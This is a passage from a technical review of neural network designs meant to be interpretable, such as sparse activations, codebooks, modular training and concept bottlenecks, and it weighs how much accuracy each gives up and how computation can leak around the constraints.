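Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce language models in which every neuron has a single meaning, and turned to analysing trained models with sparse autoencoders instead.

Extra width weakens this argument. With three neurons, one could stand for A, one for B and one for C, and no active neuron would mean D. The loss would be zero and no neuron would need two meanings. If language has no limit on useful features, some neurons would still have to share features at any width, but perhaps only rare ones.

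### Codebooks

With SoLU, a network could still recover weak signals by rescaling them. A hard limit prevents this by setting them to exactly zero. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) also removes differences in strength. It replaces a list of activations with the sum of the k most similar entries, called codes, in a learned codebook. Each code is either included or left out, so the network can't encode information in weak activations. The team added codebooks to already trained models and then continued training, which took less compute than starting from scratch.

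One test used an artificial puzzle with 100 numbered states, each of which could lead to ten others. A small transformer read sequences of states digit by digit and had to continue them. The table gives results for codebooks placed in both the attention components and the blocks of neurons.

| Codes active in each codebook | Next digit right (%) | Valid moves between states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | 46.4 | 96.8 |
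| 1 | 45.3 | 63.7 |
| 16 | 46.3 | 91.5 |
| 128 | 46.4 | 95.8 |

Accuracy on single digits hardly changed, partly because the next state is random and no model can predict it well. But with one code per codebook, the model made far more illegal moves.

The one-code model was also the easiest to read. Its codes picked out particular states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another in the blocks of neurons shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the new state.

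Performance fell more on ordinary text. A model with 410 million parameters, trained further on Wikipedia articles, had a loss of 2.41. With eight codes for each attention head, its loss was 2.74, slightly worse than the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Allowing 64 codes reduced the loss to 2.55, which is consistent with the constraint making these computations harder but not impossible.

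### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Some ordinary language models already leave most of their neurons inactive. *BitSparse* (2026) found that 82% of the activations in the neuron blocks were zero in a model with 162 million parameters, and about 93% in one with 8 billion. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits activity much further by keeping only the K largest activations in each block and setting the rest to zero. In its main model, K is 8 and each block has 8,192 neurons, so 99.9% of activations are zero.

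They trained 35 small models on simple children's stories, covering every combination of seven widths and five limits, including no limit. Each model had five layers and a list of 256 numbers per token. A width of M means 256 × M neurons per block. A simple formula fits the losses fairly well:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Suppose a network may have only 8 active neurons instead of 64. At the same width, the formula predicts that its loss will be about 3% higher (8^0.015 ≈ 1.03). Making the network w times as wide divides the loss by w^0.038, so offsetting this increase takes w = 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 times as many neurons.

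This figure is rough. Using the ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents, it could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.0 times. The formula also predicts a loss of about 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss was 1.466, an error more than half as large as the effect in the example. Extra width also doesn't always help as much as it could. The researchers regularly restarted neurons that had stopped responding, but in the widest network with eight active neurons, 23% were still inactive on almost all text.

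The example also compares one sparse network with another. An ordinary network matched the main sparse model's loss with only 1,024 neurons per block, so by that comparison the sparse model had to be eight times as wide. As with weight sparsity, the constraint required a larger network but showed no sign of ruling out any computation. But children's stories are a weak test of whether it would rule out more complicated computations.

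To measure readability, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 neurons from the passages that activated them most. The model then had to use each description to distinguish ten new passages where the neuron was active from ten where it was inactive. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per block | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
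| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model scores 0.366 above chance, compared with 0.105 for the loss-matched model. The limit on activity accounts for most of this difference, and width for a small part. The test is also somewhat less likely to give misleading results than the one for SoLU, because the new passages included some weaker activations, although strong ones were more likely to appear. All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

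The neurons also formed small circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of that probability. Some responded to words such as "something", some to a hungry character, and some promoted "eat". Of the 16 prompts tested, 15 had a sufficient circuit of at most 49 neurons, with a median of 12.

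However, small circuits may not require special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control how an ordinary language model matched verbs to their subjects. The tasks and tests differed from those used with sparse models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But if better methods can find small circuits in ordinary models, training a sparse model may improve legibility less than it appears to.

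### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also examined what happens to readable neurons when a block is too small to hold them all. They trained an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate one block of 8,192 sparse neurons. The copy was fairly close, with an error of 0.078, where 0 is perfect.

They then recorded which neurons in the two blocks tended to be active together. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each dense one. The two figures are consistent because there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one, and 8 × 20 = 160. One dense neuron combined signals about body parts, verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

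The figure of 150 may be too high because up to eight sparse neurons are active at once, and this measure doesn't show which of them is responsible for a dense neuron's activity. But the weights offer separate support, since a dense neuron's weights resembled the weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights, with a similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version.

This is direct evidence that a narrow, illegible layer can do nearly the same job as a wide, legible one. It doesn't prove that ordinary language models form this way, because the dense block learned to copy a sparse one, while an ordinary model learns from text and might organise its neurons differently.

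The sparse model is also useful for testing tools that explain finished networks, because its true units are known. When a sparse autoencoder was used to recover the direction that each sparse neuron adds to a token's list of numbers, its best matches had an average similarity of 0.46, where 1 is perfect. A transcoder, which imitates the whole block instead of re-describing its output, reached 0.71. These tools recover only part of a sparse description even when one exists, which is a reason to build sparsity into the model during training.

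### Making width affordable

A wide network takes a lot of computation even if most of its neurons are inactive, because the program has to calculate every neuron's input to find the largest. A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of this work by dividing its neurons into groups, called experts, and using only a few groups for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in such models mix fewer meanings than those in ordinary models, especially when a smaller share of the experts is active. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) also limited activity within each expert, and reported performance comparable to ordinary models on chess and text.

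Mack and colleagues used a related idea in the ParityTransformer, their design with fixed feature directions. Instead of limiting the neurons, they put a bottleneck in front of each block of neurons. A bottleneck would normally need a large stored table of feature directions. At 1.3 billion parameters, adding conventional bottlenecks of this kind made training about three times slower per token. The ParityTransformer calculates the directions when it needs them:

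1. Every feature has a number, written in binary. Each position in a token's list looks at certain digits of that number. If they include an even number of ones, the position gets a plus sign, and otherwise a minus sign.
2. The bottleneck first finds the 16 positions in the token's list with the strongest values. Each of these leads to a fixed set of further features, and the bottleneck keeps the 32 that best match the list. This leaves 48 active features out of about 33,000.
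3. It adds up the 48 patterns according to their strengths, rescales the total to the size of the original list, and passes it to the block of neurons.

In a toy version with four positions, feature 01 could have the pattern (+, −, +, −) and feature 10 the pattern (+, +, −, −). The patterns agree in two positions and differ in two, so measuring one feature picks up nothing from the other. The real patterns overlap slightly, by at most about 6% in the smaller model and 4% in the larger. The first 16 features are positions in the list, so they need no sign pattern.

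The final step rescales the signal, as normalisation does after SoLU, but it can't bring back features outside the 48.

The table compares these models with ordinary ones that reached about the same loss.

| | 203 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, ParityTransformer | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Loss, ordinary model | 3.135 | 2.828 |
| Training tokens, ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
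| Training tokens, ordinary model | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Slowdown per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |

Multiplying the last two rows shows that training takes about 14 times as long at the smaller size and 8 times as long at the larger. Mack and colleagues estimate that it takes 8 to 14 times as long at 1.3 billion parameters. Their estimate matches the 6.7-fold difference in tokens multiplied by slowdowns of 1.2 to 2.1, the range across all their designs.

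These ratios depend heavily on how the ordinary models were trained. Training usually ends with smaller and smaller changes to the weights, which lowers the loss. At 1.3 billion parameters, a second ordinary model needed 6.8 billion tokens to reach about the same loss, probably because the researchers stopped it long before this final phase. Using it as the baseline would lower the token ratio to 2.9, but the 3.0-billion-token model is the fairer comparison because it completed its planned training. The smaller ordinary model also stopped early, after 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens. A fairer baseline at that size would probably raise the ratio above 9.4, so the ratio may fall faster with size than it does in the table.

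The evidence on legibility is mixed. Known properties of a text were slightly easier to identify from a few of the ParityTransformer's features than from a few of those that sparse autoencoders found in an ordinary model. But the ParityTransformer's features did worse when a language model had to describe them and recognise new examples, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder.

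The model in these tests also differed from the one behind the estimate of 8 to 14 times. It had two extra training objectives meant to make its features clearer, and its loss was 2.842 instead of 2.808. It correctly predicted the last word of a passage 26.4% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the version without those objectives and 29.3% for the ordinary model. The estimate therefore leaves out some of the performance given up to get the features that the researchers tested.

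### Paths around the limit

Transformers have many places where computation can go. Each design limits activity in some of them and leaves the others free.

| Design | Where it limits activity | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU with normalisation | Neuron outputs, but only softly | Faint activations, attention, each token's running list |
| Codebooks | Outputs of attention heads, of neuron blocks, or both | Each token's running list, where attention looks |
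| Sparse Transformer | Neuron outputs | Attention, each token's running list |
| ParityTransformer | Inputs to neuron blocks | Attention, each token's running list, the neurons behind the bottleneck |

No design constrains the running list, which researchers call the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues left it unconstrained because an unbroken stream helps deep networks train. Features from many layers can build up there in superposition even if each layer adds only a few, and attention can then move the whole mixture to another token.

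The search for circuits in the Sparse Transformer switched off neurons but left attention running, so a circuit of 12 neurons isn't a complete account of a prediction. For one prompt, three neurons were enough to reproduce 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing them left 90% of it intact. Other neurons may have supplied the same answer, or attention may have produced much of that probability without those three.

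The ParityTransformer offers a similar hint. On three tasks, Mack and colleagues needed fewer feature edits to change its answers than they did with a sparse autoencoder. The advantage was smallest for working out which of two people receives an object, a task that ordinary models solve mainly with attention. The neurons behind each bottleneck are also still dense, so a researcher can list the features that enter a block, but what the block does with them may be as hard to follow as in an ordinary model.

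Extending the limit to attention might not reduce accuracy much. In early experiments, Mack and colleagues put their bottleneck in front of attention and reached a similar loss. But the resulting features were harder to interpret, so they abandoned the idea. They think a few active features describe well what neuron blocks do, but that researchers don't yet know the right description for attention.

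None of this shows that training moved computation into the unconstrained paths, as it seems to have done with SoLU. Ordinary transformers also use attention and the residual stream, and the constrained models may use them no more than ordinary ones do. Researchers could check by measuring whether attention contributes more in constrained models than in ordinary models with the same loss, as it should if the constraint displaces computation.

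The strength of an active feature could also carry information, and only codebooks prevent this. In the ParityTransformer, the same feature usually meant unrelated things when its value was positive and when it was negative, so the researchers counted it as two features. Smaller differences in strength could carry more information, much as concept leakage carries extra information through a layer of named concepts.

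## Does training for separate modules reduce accuracy?

In most experiments so far, training a network to divide into separate modules has reduced accuracy little or not at all. But the networks were small or only fine-tuned, and the modules often didn't perform separate functions, so a network divided this way can still be hard to explain.

A module is a group of neurons that connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network. If modules hardly interact, researchers can study each one alone and then combine the explanations. Modular training limits the interaction between modules, unlike the designs that limit how many neurons are active.

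### Measuring how well a network divides

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measure modularity with the normalised cut, or n-cut. They treat the network as a graph, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. The n-cut of a division into groups is:

n-cut = sum over groups of (weight leaving the group) / (weight attached to the group's neurons)

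A connection inside a group counts twice in the lower figure, because both of its ends are attached to the group.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, split into two groups with one of each. Connections within a group have a weight of 4, and connections between the groups have a weight of 1. The total weight attached to each group is 20. Its two internal connections contribute 2 × (4 + 4) = 16, because each is counted at both ends, and its four connections to the other group contribute 4. The n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.2, so 20% of the weight attached to a group crosses its boundary. If all eight connections had the same weight, the share would be 50%, and if the groups were completely separate, it would be zero.

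Finding the best way to divide a large network is computationally intractable, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method to divide it into 12 groups. They also shuffle the weights within each layer and divide the shuffled copies the same way, because a network with a few very large weights can be easy to divide by chance. If the trained network divides better than its shuffled copies, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible, not just their sizes.

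### How modular ordinary networks are

Ordinary networks are only slightly modular by this measure. Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. About 84% of the weight crossed group boundaries, compared with about 86% before training. Pruning (removing) the smallest 90% of the weights lowered the share to 74%, not far below the 77% in the shuffled copies. Six well-known image networks also divided better than nearly all their shuffled copies, though sometimes by tiny margins. In ResNet-50, for example, 34.4% of the weight crossed boundaries, compared with 34.9% after shuffling. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

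The task has some effect on how modular a network becomes. In one test, each picture contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. After pruning, 70.5% of the weight crossed boundaries between modules, compared with 76.5% in shuffled copies of the network. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the gap was much smaller, at 74.4% compared with 75.3%.

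### Penalties and head starts

Filan and colleagues added a penalty to make networks more modular. It applies to three numbers, calculated from the network's graph, that are small when the network is easy to divide. They tested it on a small network trained to recognize digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, training ten copies with the penalty and ten without.

| Training | Weight crossing boundaries (%) | Same, shuffled copies (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
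|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Penalty | 74.4 | 67.8 | 95.9 |
| Pruning | 59.3 | 61.9 | 93.4 |
| Penalty and pruning | 45.9 | 52.6 | 89.6 |

The researchers conclude that the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, but the table only partly supports this. Without pruning, the penalty didn't reduce accuracy, but the networks divided into modules less well than their shuffled copies. The penalty seems to have made the weights more uneven without arranging them into modules. With pruning, seven of the ten penalised networks divided better than all their shuffled copies, compared with four of the ten unpenalised ones, but the penalised networks' accuracy was 3.8 points lower. The researchers tried only one penalty strength here, so a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

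Their other method changes only the starting weights. They give each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiply the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and multiply those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. The average size of the weights stays the same, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1. After training and pruning, 48% of the weight in the digit networks crossed boundaries instead of 74%, and accuracy was 98.3% instead of 98.4%. On pictures of clothing, the share fell from 72% to 52%, and accuracy was again within 0.1 percentage points.

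So these tasks have many solutions that are about equally accurate, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. This resembles selection, although nobody checked whether the modular networks used a different algorithm or the same one in different neurons. The head start had much less effect on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image.

### Charging for long connections

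In a brain, a long connection takes up space and energy, which may be one reason why brains are modular. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which imitates this. They give every neuron a position in space and add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × sum over connections of (length × absolute weight)

A weight of 2 between neurons 3 units apart adds 6 to the sum, as much as a weight of 6 between neurons 1 unit apart. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking weights, especially on long connections, but it can get stuck when two neurons that work together start far apart. About every 200 steps, the program looks for pairs of neurons in the same layer that could exchange places, taking their connections with them. Swapping neurons doesn't change what the network computes, so the program makes any swap that shortens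 the connections. To save time, it checks swaps only for the neurons with the largest weights.

The resulting networks are sparse enough to draw, and their structure often matches that of the task. One network was trained to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, and it split into two separate parts. Another was trained to compute x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². It calculated each square once, in a single neuron, and reused the result. A third was trained to compute the distance between two points, and it passed the squared distance through a single neuron before taking the square root.

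The table shows the cost on some of the tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training | Modular training |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared squares (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Modular addition (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

On the distance formula, the loss rose elevenfold, but it is a squared error, so the typical error rose less, from about 0.01 to about 0.04. On the digits, the half-point drop in accuracy means a third more mistakes. Some of the added error comes from shrinking the weights, not from modularity. On another small task, a plain penalty on weight size raised the loss more than brain-inspired modular training did.

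The modules for modular addition were harder to interpret. The network added modulo 59 using three branches, two of which placed the numbers on circles. Removing any one branch lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters, but two out of three voters would normally be enough for a majority. The branches may be more like the frequencies in ordinary networks that learn this task, which give a clear answer only when combined. A network's branches can therefore be wired separately even when none of them can do the task alone. The branches also varied between runs, and changing the starting weights by about a millionth produced a noticeably different network.

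*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested how much each part of the method contributes. In networks that recognise digits, an automatic search looked for the circuit that detects closed loops, as in a 6 or an 8. The circuit was 98.6% sparse with the full method, 95.5% with only a plain weight penalty and 86.4% with neither, so the plain penalty accounts for most of the improvement. The search was less than 2% faster. Swapping neurons made training much slower and required almost 1.5 times as much memory.

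All these networks were tiny. Liu and colleagues could train each of theirs on a laptop processor within two hours. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the length penalty to reinforcement learning.

### Modules that don't specialise

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried modular training on larger networks, including language models. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into four equal clusters and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them:

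total loss = task loss − λ × C

C = (squared weights inside clusters) / (all squared weights)

The clusters are chosen arbitrarily before training. With four clusters, C would be about 0.25 by chance. Ordinary training hardly raises C above chance. For example, an image network split into two clusters reached about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance.

The effect on performance varied. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component completely divided into modules. It used much the same frequencies as an ordinary network, so the constraint didn't seem to change the algorithm it learned. A modular image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was over 95% accurate on every class. For GPT-2, Golechha and colleagues increased C in the blocks of neurons only until performance began to fall, so they chose the levels they report to avoid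 a loss. But when they fine-tuned Gemma, a language model with a billion parameters, on chemistry questions, the modular version did worse than the ordinary one.

Modular training did produce smaller circuits. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits for single classes had on average 61% more parameters than the modular network's, so the modular circuits were about 38% smaller. OpenAI reported a much larger reduction, sixteenfold, for weight sparsity.

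To test whether the clusters had separate functions, the researchers ran the network with only one cluster switched on, then with only that cluster switched off. On CIFAR-10, one cluster was enough to recognise trucks, and the network failed to recognise them without it. But the clusters of an ordinary network, divided in the same way, specialised just as much. In Gemma, hardly any cluster specialised in a type of chemistry question, with or without modular training. In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually couldn't make the right prediction alone.

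Some earlier results were more optimistic. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) presented a similar method as an aid to interpretability, but Golechha withdrew the paper in July 2025. An earlier version of the 2025 paper also reported that modular language models could handle most examples with one or two clusters, while ordinary ones often needed three or four. The revised version finds no such specialisation, although it notes that clusters might specialise in something finer than the categories tested.

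The clusters unsurprisingly failed to specialise, because the loss doesn't reward specialisation. Four clusters that each do a quarter of every task can incur as low a penalty as four that each handle one kind of task. The small drop in accuracy from modular training is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy would drop if each module had a single, understandable job.

Even deciding which neurons do the same job is difficult. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped the neurons of digit classifiers in two ways, by what makes them respond and by how they affect the output. The two groupings had little in common. A module whose neurons respond to similar inputs may therefore contain neurons that affect the output differently.

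### Neurons that respond to one class

*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested a much stricter form of specialisation, in single neurons. A neuron in an image network is class-selective if it responds much more to one class than to the others, for example if it is active only for trucks. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that could reward or penalise selectivity.

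- Rewarding selectivity significantly lowered accuracy in every network and on every dataset they tried.
- Penalising it raised the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image network, by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.
- In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%.

So ordinary training can produce more selectivity than is useful, and adding more does harm. One likely reason is that classes can't share class-selective neurons. A neuron that detects wheels helps to recognise both cars and trucks, but if every neuron has to serve one class, the network must learn to detect wheels twice. Sharing features also requires fewer neurons. Eight yes-or-no features have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, enough to distinguish 200 classes, while a network with one neuron per class needs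 200 neurons.

A group of neurons avoids much of this problem because its members can respond to anything and can represent features jointly. For example, a group for vehicles could contain one wheel detector that serves both cars and trucks. Modular training also doesn't specify what each group is for, whereas rewarding class selectivity ties neurons to categories that people chose. If each module had to serve a single class, modules might well lose accuracy for the same reason that neurons do.

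Class selectivity is also a poor measure of legibility. A neuron that detects wheels is easy to understand, but it isn't selective for one class. The experiments show that forcing neurons to match the final labels is harmful, but they don't show whether forcing neurons to have other clear meanings would be.

### What passes between modules

Some tasks need modules to cooperate. Lange and colleagues give the example of a cluttered scene, where knowing what an object is helps to locate it, and knowing where it is helps to identify it. They warn that strictly separating modules could be counterproductive for this reason.

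Modules can still share results under a length penalty. In the network that computed sums of squares, all three outputs used the same first square. Sharing takes fewer connections than computing the square three times, so the penalty favors it. The shared result was also easy to read, because each square had its own neuron.

But counting the links between modules doesn't limit how much information each link carries. Suppose one module adds the units of two numbers and another adds the tens. The second module needs only the carry. If it also needed the units digit, the first module could send both through one link as 10 × carry + digit, so 15 would mean "carry 1, digit 5". The count would be one link in either case. Liu and colleagues found something similar in a transformer that had to infer a slope from an example. Pairs of neurons jointly encoded the slope in a non-linear way, and no single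 neuron held it.

The measure that Golechha and colleagues use has another loophole because it squares the weights. In the small example network above, 20% of the weight crosses between groups, but C is 64/68, or 94%, so the crossing weights make up only about 6% of the squared total. A network could therefore score well while still passing a strong signal between groups, if the signal is spread over many weak links. A single link with a weight of 4 adds 16 to the squared total. If 16 neurons carry the same signal, each can pass it on with a weight of 0.25, which keeps the signal just as strong but adds only 1 to the total. This would be displacement through faint signals, as seems to have happened with SoLU. The length penalty is harder to get around this way because it uses absolute weights, and 16 × 0.25 is still 4.

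There is no direct evidence that trained networks use this loophole. A network with no links between its clusters, such as the transformer for modular addition, can't use it. But modular addition is unusually easy to divide, because separate parts can each score the possible answers and only have to add up their scores at the end. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the penalty covered only the blocks of neurons, so attention and the residual stream could still mix information from different clusters. Sparse links may not give clusters distinct functions either. Lange and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which modules with extremely few connections between them didn't always process information separately.

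Cutting the links also leaves less room for superposition. Golechha and colleagues point out that dividing a layer enormously reduces the number of features it can store. The number it can compute falls much less. Adler and Shavit show that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, so four separate modules of n/4 neurons can together compute about a quarter as many as an undivided layer. Doubling the layer's width makes up for this without adding weights, since 4 × (2n/4)² = n². By this estimate, modularity adds a fairly small limit on what a network can learn, unless many features depend on inputs from several modules at once.

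### Experts as modules

Mixture-of-experts models are modular by design. A small component called a router selects which experts process each token, and its selections are a visible record of which modules were used. The clusters in modular training have no such component, and all of them normally run on every input.

Golechha and colleagues describe two attempts to make the experts themselves readable. In Monet (Park and colleagues, 2024), the experts learn during training to handle different types of input, without anyone assigning the types. In gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues, 2024), researchers assign each expert its task in advance by controlling which parts of the network a training example can change. A user can then remove an ability by removing the expert that learned it.

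Assigning tasks to experts gives each one a known purpose, but someone has to list the tasks and label the training data, and an ability that isn't on the list has no designated expert. Letting the specialities emerge during training avoids these problems, but people then have to work out what each expert does. In either case, the experts in a transformer usually read from and write to the same residual stream, so one expert's output can depend on another's even without a direct link.

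Any accuracy lost by making experts readable is hard to separate from the effects of other design choices. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, for example, combined experts with a limit on active neurons. Such a model can also have many more neurons than an ordinary one for the same computation per token, and the extra neurons could make up for accuracy lost to specialisation. A fairer test would compare it with a mixture-of-experts model that has the same number and size of experts, but no pressure to make them readable.

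## What happens when predictions must pass through named concepts?

A model that must predict through a list of named concepts loses accuracy when the list leaves out something useful. Researchers can often recover the accuracy, but usually by letting extra information through, either in the concept scores or in unnamed channels. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts, performs fairly well for the compute it used. But everything its network computes can still reach the output, so its performance is weak evidence about how well named concepts would work alone.

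### From a photograph to concepts to a species

Modular training leaves people to work out what each module does. A concept bottleneck avoids this by giving each unit in one layer a name before training starts. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in its current form in 2020. The network first gives every concept a score between 0 and 1, then predicts the answer from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. Each training example needs concept labels as well as the right answer, and training combines two losses:

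total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The concept loss rises when the scores don't match the labels.

Suppose a network has to tell northern cardinals from summer tanagers, which are both red, and the photograph shows a cardinal.

| Concept | Label | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| Crest | 1 | 0.8 | 3 | −2 |
| Webbed feet | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

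The weighted sums are 4.2 for the cardinal and 2.0 for the tanager, which gives the cardinal a probability of 90%. The task loss is therefore 0.11, and the concept loss, averaged over the three concepts, is 0.14. A person who sees that the bird has no crest can correct that score to 0, which lowers the probability of a cardinal to 14%.

In early concept bottlenecks, people labelled the concepts by hand, which kept the lists short. Panousis and Marcos (2026) write in *Clarity* that accuracy dropped significantly as a result. Accuracy doesn't have to drop, because when many models are about equally good, one of them may need only the listed concepts. But if the list above had no entry for crests, both birds would have the same correct scores, and no second stage could tell them apart.

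Later designs used vision-language models, which learn to match images with text and so can score an image against any concept written in words. The lists grew to thousands of concepts without hand labelling, and accuracy recovered. According to Panousis and Marcos, the longer lists made the explanations harder to read and worsened another problem.

### How a score for red wings can reveal the species

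That problem is concept leakage, in which a score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose "red wing" is the only concept on the list and both species have red wings. If the scores reflected only whether a bird has red wings, the network would have to guess the species, with a task loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Suppose the network gives cardinals a score of 0.97 and tanagers 0.92. A reader would take both scores to mean "yes, it has a red wing" and would hardly notice the difference. But the second stage can multiply the score by 100 and subtract 94.5, which gives +2.5 for cardinals and −2.5 for tanagers. It then gives the right species a probability of 92%.

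| | Honest scores | Leaking scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's score | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Tanager's score | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Average concept loss | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| Task loss | 0.69 | 0.08 |

When the network trains on both losses at once, the leak lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 23. Even then, the network could use scores of 0.97 and 0.96 with larger weights, which would be just as accurate and would lower the total loss until λ reached about 120. The second stage amplifies the small difference between scores, much as normalisation did for SoLU. The computation has moved into the decimal places of a score that people read as yes or no.

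Mahinpei et al. and Margeloiu et al. wrote about leakage in concept bottlenecks in 2021. Researchers who trained networks to recognise attributes had met a similar problem earlier. Panousis and Marcos describe classifiers that scored well even on traits that aren't visible in a picture, by using cues that tend to occur with those traits.

### Attempts to stop the leak

Each attempted fix has a drawback. In Koh and colleagues' method, the second stage can be trained separately, on the true concept labels instead of the network's scores. This stops it from learning to use small differences between scores, but also from learning to handle the first stage's mistakes, which it will encounter in use.

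Another approach adds a side channel for information that the concepts miss. The network then no longer has to encode the species in its "red wing" score to get the answer right, but part of the model becomes a black box again. A third approach is to choose concepts that cover what the task needs, but for many real tasks no such set of concepts exists.

Leakage is also hard to measure. One test is to cover the relevant part of a photograph. If hiding the wing barely changes the score for "red wing", the score must depend on something else. This test works for visible parts of an object but is harder to apply to a concept such as "formal tone" in a text.

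Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the information in the decimals, but a network could still mark the wrong concepts, which is the form of leakage that Panousis and Marcos study.

### Short explanations with the wrong concepts

People find an explanation with thousands of concepts hard to use, so many designs use only a few for each image. Panousis and Marcos tested three such designs, each with a learned mask that switches concepts on or off for each image before the weighted sum. Training adjusts the mask to improve classification and keep few concepts active, but the objective has no term that favors concepts actually present in the image.

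A network can still use a short list of concepts as an arbitrary code. There are 4,950 ways to choose two concepts out of 100, more than enough to give each of 200 bird species its own pair. The network could therefore classify well with two concepts per bird even if neither described the bird. Panousis and Marcos use "flexibility" to mean a model's ability to improve its accuracy by departing from what the concepts mean.

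Standard accuracy scores can hide a model's failure to identify concepts. If 10 of 100 concepts are present and a model marks none of them, 90% of its yes-or-no judgements are still right. Panousis and Marcos instead measure precision, the share of the concepts a model activates that are really present, so a model that activates five concepts and gets two right scores 40%. Their overall measure, Clarity, combines precision with classification accuracy and sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive.

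They found that designs with similar accuracy differed markedly in how well their active concepts matched the images, and that high accuracy often came with low precision. In a study with people, Clarity followed users' trust more closely than standard measures did. But it needs reliable concept labels, and it would miss the leak in the example above, where precision was perfect because "red wing" was correct for both birds.

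### Building 33,000 concepts for a language model

The concepts needed to describe bird species are easy to choose, but a language model has to write about nearly everything. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to build a concept vocabulary large enough for that and train a model on it. They work at Guide Labs, a company that develops inherently interpretable models. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced a commercial platform that runs on Steerling-8B, so the company has an interest in showing that legibility does little to limit what models can learn.

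To make the list, the team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model tag each one. This produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters, had a language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates. After they added a few labels for things such as tone, the final list had 33,732 concepts. Another model then labelled the training text chunk by chunk.

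The concept names seem reasonable, but the labelling model's assignments of concepts to text are noisy. Nine people looked at the words most associated with each of 100 concepts and found a recognisable concept in 55% of their judgements and mostly noise in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by other people scored 3.50. But when the labelling model assigned concepts to new text, an AI judge rated their relevance at only 2.94 out of 5 on average.

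### Named concepts, unnamed concepts and the rest

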